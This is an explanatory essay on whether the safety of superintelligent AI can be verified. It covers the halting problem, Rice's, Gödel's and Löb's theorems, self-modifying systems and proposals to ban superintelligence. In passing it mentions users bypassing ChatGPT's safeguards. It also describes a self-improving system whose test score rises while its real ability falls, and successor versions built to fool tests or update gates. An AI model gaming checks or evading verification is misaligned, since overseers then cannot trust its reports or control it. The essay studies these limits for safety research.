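# Is the safety of superintelligent AI unverifiable forever, or only for now?

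## What would it mean to verify that a superintelligent AI is safe, and what could prevent it?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build one within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban with more than 71,000 signatures. Verifying such a system means establishing, before anyone relies on it, that it meets a stated safety requirement to a stated degree of confidence. Some researchers think this will always be impossible, while others attribute the difficulty to the current state of the science, which could improve.

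Ordinary testing falls short of verification in this sense. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests can reveal unsafe behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. Instead of relying on tests alone, Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a specification, which states the requirement precisely; a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. They grade verifiers from level 0, which offers no guarantee, through various kinds of testing up to level 9, which proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10, where the proof is also short enough for a person to read. They count only levels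 8 and above as strong guarantees.

### Four choices inside the claim

The claim that safety can be verified has several meanings, and a person can consistently accept it in one sense and reject it in another. The meaning depends on four choices.

Verifying that one particular system is safe can be easy, but building a verifier that works on any possible system is much harder. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that people can check a tic-tac-toe program line by line and know that it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves the claim in the title, but also reports simulations on 2.2 million random programs in which the difficulties came from programs built to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)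 Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also rules out a universal verifier, but allows that someone might be able to certify one fixed system at one instant, though this might take more resources than anyone has.

Verification can also provide different degrees of confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research programmes that aim to build a system that meets its specification either outright or with a guaranteed probability. That probability can be far below certainty. Suppose someone proves that a system obeys its specification relative to a world model, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system then obeys the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps but about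 37% over a million, so even a small chance of error per step can leave only a weak guarantee over a long period of operation.

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that certainty is impossible even in theory, because every verifier needs another verifier to check it. He accepts that more checking can raise the probability of correctness, limited only by the resources people are willing to spend. But he doesn't consider a high probability enough when human existence is at stake, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" in that case.

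A guarantee may also cover every situation or only stated ones. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may, for example, start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore describe a car whose makers prove it safe for a listed set of scenarios. Monitors detect departures from the list, and a backup system then takes over under a smaller set of rules. It is less clear what such a list would look like for a superintelligence, since powerful AI is likely to create situations that nobody has seen before.

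Somebody also has to do the checking, with or without tools. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person would need more than six months to read it at one line a second without sleep. An independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

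A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked separately whether the proof was valid and whether it proved the right statement. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The checking tools must also be trusted, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in newly found bugs in Lean's core and other proof checkers. Breitner's answer was a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the communities used it on Alpöge's proof.

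### A checker that can say "don't know"

A small example, in a setting that Pérez-Acle uses, shows what people can ask of a verifier. The requirement is that a program never opens a safe. The programs take no input and cannot alter their own code. The checker first reads the code and outputs "safe" if the command OPEN appears nowhere in it. Otherwise, the checker runs a sealed-off copy of the program for 1,000 steps and outputs "unsafe" if the copy reaches an OPEN command. If the copy does not reach one, the checker outputs "don't know".

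The checker returns "safe" for a program that prints a greeting and "unsafe" for one that counts to ten and then opens the safe. If the second program counts to a million instead, the checker returns "don't know" because it stops too early. It also returns "don't know" for a harmless program that opens the safe only if 2 + 2 = 5.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system. The toy checker is sound, since a program without an OPEN command cannot open anything. A verifier is complete if it certifies every safe system. The toy checker is not complete, because it doesn't certify the 2 + 2 = 5 program, which is safe. (Writers on bug-finding tools often use "complete" differently, for a tool that raises no false alarms.) Either property is easy to achieve on its own. A checker that always returned "don't know" would be sound, and one that always returned "safe" would be complete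 but would also certify every unsafe system.

The toy can be improved. A rule that the output is "safe" whenever the copy stops within 1,000 steps without opening anything would let the 2 + 2 = 5 program pass and keep the toy sound. More rules would move more programs out of the "don't know" pile. But Pérez-Acle describes a harder case, a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running the program for longer could reveal that it is unsafe but could never show that it is safe.

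A certificate would help. This is extra information, such as a proof, that lets a checker confirm a claim without finding the answer themselves. For an unsafe program, the certificate can be the number of the step at which the safe opens, and the checker only has to run the program that far. For the Goldbach program, a certificate of safety would amount to a proof of the conjecture.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed, sound verifier of a certain broad kind will fail to certify some cases that follow the rules, so even a cleverer verifier of that kind would leave some cases at "don't know". How much this matters depends on who chooses the program. A gatekeeper who must rule on everything that strangers submit will meet the hard cases. A builder who gets "don't know" must give up that design but can try a simpler one.

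### What could stand in the way

An in-principle limit is one that no advance in science, computing power or effort could remove. A contingent limit exists because of present knowledge, tools or resources, and could go away. People call both "impossible." Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the word can refer to a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that."

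| Barrier | What stops the verifier | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical impossibility | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case | In-principle |
| Intractability | An algorithm exists but needs more time or memory than anyone could supply | Could be either |
| Human understanding | People cannot follow the system or the evidence about it | Could be either |
| No specification | Nobody has stated precisely what safety requires | Could be either |
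| Immature science | The necessary theory and tools do not exist yet | Contingent |
| Lack of time | The system arrives before the means to verify it | Contingent |

One barrier is logical impossibility. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is called "undecidable" if no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A proof of undecidability is permanent, but it covers only the exact question it was about, and changing any of the four points above makes a different question.

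A question is intractable if an algorithm could settle it, but only with more time or memory than anyone could supply. Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes intractability from undecidability and uses "unverifiability" to cover both. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) classes the verification of AI safety as a "coNP-complete" problem. In such problems, a flaw is quick to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a flaw or rules one out in every case. If no such method exists, the worst cases will remain infeasible to verify however good computers become. But the systems engineers want to check may be easier than the worst cases, and then the limit is contingent.

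Whether human understanding is a lasting barrier to verification depends largely on what a person has to understand. If someone must follow a superintelligence's reasoning to vouch for its safety, the barrier may well be permanent, at least for brains like ours. Dalrymple and colleagues think people could need to understand much less. Given a formal proof of safety, people need to trust only the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

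The Riemann proof could be checked against a precise statement, but nobody has such a statement of safety for an AI that acts in the world at large. Narrow requirements can be specified. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because people disagree about borderline cases of harm and the effects of advice depend on countless facts about the world. *The Alignment Trap* argues that failing to specify even one critical safety rule is enough to make the whole effort fail. If there is a fact about what people mean by safety, somebody might eventually finish writing it down, but otherwise no amount of work will produce the specification.

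Immature science is the clearest example of a limit that need not be permanent. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. On this view, the verification gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can reliably establish about their safety, is like the gap between the bridges of the 1870s and the theory of the time. Lack of time need not be a permanent limit either, but it can prevent verification just as completely. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing.

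### The argument for prohibition

The dispute has reached legislatures: Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. One argument for a ban, the prohibition argument, makes verification the deciding issue. In its simplest form it runs:

1. An unsafe superintelligence could do irreversible harm.
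2. Nobody should therefore build a superintelligence without first showing that it is safe.
3. Nobody can show in advance that a superintelligence is safe.
4. So nobody should build one.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 depends on irreversibility. With most technologies, people build, watch for failures and repair them. This works only if people survive the failures and still have the power to act on them.

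Premises 2 and 3 must use "showing that a system is safe" in the same sense. If premise 2 requires certainty, a proof that certainty is unattainable is enough to establish premise 3. If premise 2 requires only that the probability of disaster stay below an agreed figure, the same proof does not support premise 3.

Premise 3 also has two readings:

- 3a. Nobody will ever be able to show it.
- 3b. Nobody can show it yet.

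The conclusion follows for today on either reading, but 3a supports a permanent ban, while 3b supports a ban only until verification becomes possible.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known defender of 3a. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yampolskiy's case as numbered premises and includes the comparison of permanent control over a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. Gumbau Mezquita uses theorems about computation to reach a similar position about any AI that is fully general and keeps modifying itself.

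The main statement of 3b is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It calls research on aligning AI "too nascent" and proposes a worldwide halt, potentially for decades, until developers can proceed safely. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls for a prohibition with a condition for lifting it. Dalrymple and colleagues reject 3a. They think research on specifications, world models and verifiers could plausibly deliver the guarantees that today's tests cannot.

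## Does computability theory show that safety cannot be verified?

Computability theory studies which problems an algorithm can solve given all the time and memory it needs. Its impossibility proofs hold forever, so people who think that nobody will ever verify a superintelligence often rely on them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026) calls perfect alignment of AI agents "mathematically unattainable" because of theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. An earlier paper that drew wide press coverage, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian et al., 2021), derived the conclusion in its title from Turing's theorem about the halting problem.

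### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that prints a greeting, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that determines, correctly and in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written one. Call it WillStop. Anyone could then write a short program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program p and does the following:

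1. Use WillStop to find out whether p stops when its input is its own code.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops forever if WillStop predicts that it will stop, and stops if WillStop predicts that it will loop forever. WillStop is wrong either way, so it cannot be right about every program. The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* builds a similar program, which would have to stop if and only if it ran forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares WillStop to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails if one author looks up the entry for their own book and does the opposite.

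The proof holds however fast or clever WillStop is. An AI that runs on a computer is a program, so a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem either.

Half of the problem is easy, though, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. A program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one or never, and no method can identify every program that runs forever. If such a method existed, somebody could alternate its steps with the program's own, and one of the two would eventually settle each case, which would solve the unsolvable halting problem.

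### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a favourable situation for safety testers. A superintelligence is perfectly isolated, so it cannot hurt anyone, and experts must decide whether to let it out. They want two algorithms. Harm(R, D) determines whether running a program R on input D would harm people. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise.

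To show that Harm cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues write another program, which takes any program T and any input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

The first instruction runs T in isolation, so nothing T does can hurt anyone. If T never stops, the computer never reaches the second instruction. If T stops, the computer goes on to run HarmHumans(), which by definition harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.

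Suppose now that Harm exists. We could then find out whether T stops on I by giving Harm the code of HaltHarm, together with T and I, without running HaltHarm. If Harm returns "true", T stops, and if it returns "false", T runs forever. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, since its decision to block or allow HaltHarm would also reveal whether T stops.

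Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof is similar to the one above but replaces HarmHumans() with a program that has the property. The combined program behaves like that program if T stops and does nothing if T runs forever, so an algorithm that could always detect the property could also determine whether T stops. (If doing nothing also counts as having the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it.) Melo and colleagues list examples of questions the theorem covers, including whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever acts outside its allowed set.

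Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to the text of their code. A checker can easily determine whether a program is longer than 100 lines or contains the command OPEN.

### One program at a time

These theorems rule out an algorithm that is right about every program. They do not rule out a proof about one program that somebody has chosen. Here is a program that contains the dangerous command and never stops:

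```
n = 0
repeat forever:
    n = n + 2
    if n is odd: OPEN
```

The toy checker would return "don't know" after 1,000 steps, and even a billion steps of testing would not establish whether the program is safe. But a short proof shows that it is. The number n starts even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so n is never odd. The statement "n is always even" can serve as a certificate. A checker needs to confirm only that the statement is true at the start, that each pass through the loop keeps it true, and that the safe stays shut while it is true.

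The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection a month after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues came out. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Its behaviour is easy to predict. CSER also compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

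Alfonseca and colleagues write that their result excludes a "single algorithm" for arbitrary cases, and that in practice people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. This is true of a checker that must always return "harmful" or "harmless". But a sound verifier can avoid errors by returning "don't know", and a cautious version of Control could block every program that gets this answer. It would then contain every dangerous program but also block some harmless ones. The impossibility proof depends on the requirement that Control let every harmless program run.

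How often sound checking methods reach a verdict depends on the programs and on the requirement. Pérez-Acle ran such methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. When the question was whether a program ever performs a forbidden operation, they reached a verdict on 98.2% of the programs. When the question was whether a program's published output depends on a secret, they reached a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. None of the verdicts was wrong. These programs are very short, and the rates for useful software could be quite different.

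### What happened to the busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues gave an example of how hard these questions are even for tiny programs. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, and its number of "states" measures the size of the table. A busy beaver is a machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. To identify it, people need to know which of the other machines never stop. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had managed to prove whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. They thought it reasonable to assume that determining whether a superintelligence is harmful would be harder still, since it would be vastly more complex.

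An online collaboration has since determined whether each five-state machine stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, that covers 181,385,789 machines. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the result. No universal method exists, so the collaborators wrote many partial ones, each handling a large family of machines, and then proved the last 13 cases individually. One of those 13 machines runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to loop, so nobody could have settled it by running it step by step.

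Most of their methods work like the proof about even numbers. They find a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Such a proof can cover an endless run without simulating it, which counts against another claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that any solution to the harm problem must simulate the program.

The success does not extend much further. Blanchard and colleagues believe that determining whether some six-state machines stop is already mathematically hard. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, showed that the 744-state machine runs forever. A "don't know" about a single program can therefore be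 temporary even when it has lasted a long time.

### Would a superintelligence be an arbitrary program?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that people only need to check particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its language contains the command HarmHumans(). These assumptions make their argument stronger than it first appears, because undecidability can affect even one fixed program if it accepts infinitely many inputs. For example, if R runs whatever program it receives, including any harmful commands, no algorithm can determine for every input whether R will do harm.

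But nobody needs such an algorithm to see that R is unsafe, because some inputs are programs that do harm straight away. R could be modified to skip the command HarmHumans() while still simulating any program it receives. The new R could carry out every computation that the old one could, but it would not execute the harmful command on any input. So the ability to run arbitrary computations does not by itself make safety unprovable, because safety depends on which results can reach the outside world.

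In this example, all the harm comes from a single command that somebody can disconnect. An AI that talks to people has no such command, because any of its sentences might do harm. Pérez-Acle likewise cautions that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm. The lack of a specification of harm is a serious problem, but it does not follow from computability theory.

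CSER answers the assumption differently, arguing that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people still run only the "programs" they have some reason to run. The comparison is not very reassuring because, as CSER admits, people are hard to predict. CSER hopes that engineers can make software more transparent than people are, but it also warns that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

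Alfonseca and colleagues do not think that restricting the AI would help. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They say that a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. Using such a language does not rule out a proof of safety, since CSER's harmless program and the one about even numbers can both be written in it. The open-ended input is a bigger difficulty, because a proof must cover every situation that the system could meet. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as the one about even numbers does. Undecidability therefore does not settle whether anyone can find such a proof for a particular capable AI.

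### Safe programs that the axioms cannot certify

Gumbau Mezquita gives a broader argument about an AI that does not rewrite itself. In this account, a verifier must deal with either an unlimited or a finite range of situations, and theorems count against verification in both cases. For the unlimited range, Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Gödel showed in 1931 that if a system of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs a computer can check, then it cannot prove or refute some statements. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that any system of axioms rich enough to reason about a general AI will leave some true claims about safety unproved.

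Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from ZF alone. Replacing the machine's instruction to stop with one to open the safe gives one fixed program that is safe if ZF is consistent, but that no verifier relying only on ZF could soundly certify.

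So Gödel's theorem, unlike Rice's, applies to individual programs, but the limit depends on the axioms. Someone who adds the consistency of ZF as an axiom can prove the program safe almost immediately, although the larger system has unprovable statements of its own. The program is also unusual, because people designed it to depend on the consistency of the axioms. Gödel's theorem guarantees that any given set of axioms leaves some true safety claims unprovable. It gives no reason to expect that the claim about a particular AI is one of them, especially if the developers designed the AI with a proof in mind.

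### Does it help that real computers are finite?

Unlike Turing machines, real computers have finite memory. Without outside input, such a computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps from there. Its behaviour is therefore decidable, though checking it may take impractically long. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single fixed, finite system, but argues that a guarantee covering all finite systems is still impossible.

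The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. In logic, a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. The objects could be memory cells and moments in time, with a relation that holds when a given cell contains a 1 at a given moment. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure without also listing some that are not.

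This, too, follows from the halting problem. For any program, one can write a sentence that describes a run of the program from start to finish. If the program stops, the run is finite, and some finite structure fits the description. If the program never stops, no finite structure fits, so the sentence "there is no such run" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually confirm, for each program that runs forever, that it never stops, and no algorithm can do that.

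Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible combination of hardware and environment, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. That conclusion is too strong if it concerns one AI and one safety requirement. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures, but people can still prove many individual sentences. For example, it is easy to prove that "if the objects stand in a line, one of them is last" is true in every finite structure. Most developers would also be content with a guarantee for the hardware they plan to use. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that modifies itself could move to a configuration that nobody chose, but that argument doesn't apply to fixed systems.

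Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from these results: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A sound and complete verifier would decide every case correctly. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out such a verifier for all finite structures together. For a single structure, it would take too long in the worst cases, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

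The trilemma allows verifiers to give up completeness, and some working systems do. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code similarly requires each program to come with a proof that a simple checker can confirm. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI under such a rule could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex. That would make the AI less useful, not less safe, but a developer who could certify only a much weaker AI would have reason to skip certification.

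### Restricting AI to programs that stop

Melo and colleagues agree that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI meets a requirement. But they argue that developers should start from a few components that provably meet the requirement and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary AI and then try to check it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of them safe by construction.

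Melo and colleagues also propose that every AI should be certain to stop. They assume that somebody has supplied a "judge", a program that approves or rejects any output, given the input that led to it. A judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle one could run the judge on the output for each of them. They suggest a method that needs less computation, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default.

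The guarantee can fail when developers put the network in a loop. A language model may keep producing text and never reach the marker that ends it, and an agent may call the model again and again. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that stop on every input. Take a program that receives a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, opens the safe if T has stopped by then, and finishes. This program always finishes, but it is safe for every n if and only if T never stops, so no algorithm can determine the safety of all programs of this kind. The problem does not arise for the network in Melo and colleagues' example because its inputs have a fixed length. Setting one maximum number of steps for all inputs would also avoid the problem, because the program could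 read only a limited amount of input before it had to stop.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that considering only finite programs that stop leaves the difficulty in another form. Checking one such system is possible in principle but can be infeasible, and checking all of them at once is still undecidable. Both points are correct, but they don't refute the proposal to build an AI from proven parts, which does not require a method for checking all systems. Melo and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that stopping does not make an AI aligned, and they say that writing the judge would be the main difficulty in practice.

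### What remains permanently impossible

No future algorithm, however intelligent, will be able to determine correctly, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program will ever do some forbidden thing. Allowing some chance of error on each program doesn't help, because Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that used random choices and was right about every program with a probability of at least two-thirds could be turned into one that was always right. Requiring correct verdicts on most programs, rather than all, does make a difference.

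A sound verifier also cannot certify every safe program, even if it can search for proofs forever. Pérez-Acle proves this by constructing a program that looks for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the verifier accepted such a certificate, the program would open the safe, and the verifier would not be sound. A sound verifier therefore never certifies the program, which searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is longer than the verifier by only a small amount, about 940 characters for four small checkers of between 64 and 409 characters. People can improve the verifier so that it certifies this program, but the same construction then gives another safe program that the improved verifier cannot certify.

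Some requirements are harder to confirm than others. If a program is going to open the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it happen. But if a program must eventually answer every request, no general method can confirm either that it meets this requirement or that it breaks it. The easiest requirements to confirm are those that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules for AI agents in this form where possible.

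These results do not allow an adversary to get an unsafe program past a sound verifier. The self-checking program is safe, and the verifier only fails to certify it. Proving that nobody will ever be able to verify a superintelligence would require showing that sound verifiers cannot certify any possible superintelligence. The theorems of Turing, Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot do not show this.

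## Can a safety proof survive when a system rewrites itself?

A proof that a program is safe covers only the code that somebody checked. If the program writes a new version of itself, the proof may not apply to that version. An AI that never opens the safe could replace itself with a faster AI that does. People could check the new version too, but the upgrades might come quickly, and each version might be harder to check than the last. It would be better to have a guarantee, before the first upgrade, that every later version will also be safe.

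### Rice's theorem applied to updates

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can guarantee that an AI will stay safe if it can change itself without restriction. In the argument, self-modification is a fixed rule that takes any program's code and returns the code of its next version. For the argument to hold, programs that behave identically must have successors that behave identically. The rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that does nothing must count as unsafe both before and after the update.

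An update preserves a program's safety status if a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. If some programs keep their status and others don't, depending only on how they behave, then Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next update will preserve its status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a system's next version will be safe, even when people know the current version is. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and would no longer call such a system general.

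Neither conclusion follows from the theorem. Suppose each program is meant to print one number and is safe if it prints any number except 7. Each update adds 2 to the number. This example meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. A program that prints 5 is safe but its successor is not, and a program that prints nothing is unsafe and stays that way. The theorem holds here because no algorithm can work out what every program will print. But anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that it prints a number, so they can run it to find out what the number is, and the next version is safe unless that number is 5. If the first version prints 0, later versions print 2, 4, 6 and so on. The system never stops changing, but a short proof shows that every version is safe, because all the numbers are even and 7 is odd.

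For some update rules, knowing that the current version is safe doesn't help show that the next one is. Suppose the safety requirement concerns only how a program responds to the input 0, and each new version responds to 0 as the old one responded to 1. A proof that the old version is safe then gives no information about the new one, and no algorithm can predict the response to 1 for every program. Whether a safety proof can survive therefore depends on the update rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system limited to a small set of permitted changes can fall outside the theorem, though it loses some ability to improve.

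Gumbau Mezquita has a separate argument about testing. If a checker observes only a finite number of responses from each version, there is a sequence of versions that respond correctly in every test and wrongly everywhere else. The checker approves all of these unsafe versions. This is a serious problem for a developer who relies on re-running a test suite after each update. The argument doesn't affect a checker that uses proofs about the code, since the proof about even numbers covers infinitely many versions without running any of them.

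### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

A system could be designed to change itself only when it has a proof that the new version is safe. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, follows a similar rule. It rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will increase the value it expects to achieve.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a rule that accepts or rejects each change a "gate". They prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. To do this, they construct a new version of the system that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, much as WillStop is when it has to predict Contrary. Hiding the gate's code makes such a version harder to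 write, but one still exists.

A gate that accepts only changes with proofs keeps out bad changes, but Moser and colleagues show that it also rejects infinitely many real improvements. One reason is that proving an improvement can require proving that the old version would never finish a task, and no sound method can prove this in every case where it is true.

A system can still adopt only changes that it can prove safe. If the first version is safe and every replacement comes with a valid proof of safety, then every version is safe, however many there are. Each new version must not act until its proof has passed the check, because it could otherwise do harm in the meantime. The system may also get stuck at some version because every possible successor is too hard to prove safe.

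It matters that the gate uses proofs of safety rather than scores. Moser and colleagues give an example that works like this with ten tasks. The first version can do all ten, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the system can do at all has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate's check was correct each time, because the score did rise. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

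### Löb's theorem and the problem of self-trust

A harder problem arises if the new version will choose its actions by looking for proofs that they are safe. To approve the new version, the old one must show that those proofs will be reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 report on "tiling agents", agents whose important properties carry over from each version to the next, like a pattern repeated across tiles.

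The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of axioms to which Gödel's theorem applies, and let S be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

*If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.*

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of S only if it already proves S. This is surprising, since it seems harmless to assume that whatever T proves is true. But the theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

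1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false" to T. The larger system can then prove that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. So the larger system can prove that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "S is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

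Now imagine an AI that takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Its reasoning would go as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The AI cannot list those actions in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the AI has not found.
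3. So the AI needs a general principle: for every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
5. If T proved the principle for all actions, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

The AI cannot approve the successor, even though the successor's reasoning is exactly as reliable as its own. This is called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the AI cannot even confirm that its reasoning was sound before the modification.

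In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) place the obstacle within the wider problem of reasoning reliably about agents that are more intelligent than the reasoner. They call this problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They also wrote a longer paper about it, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015).

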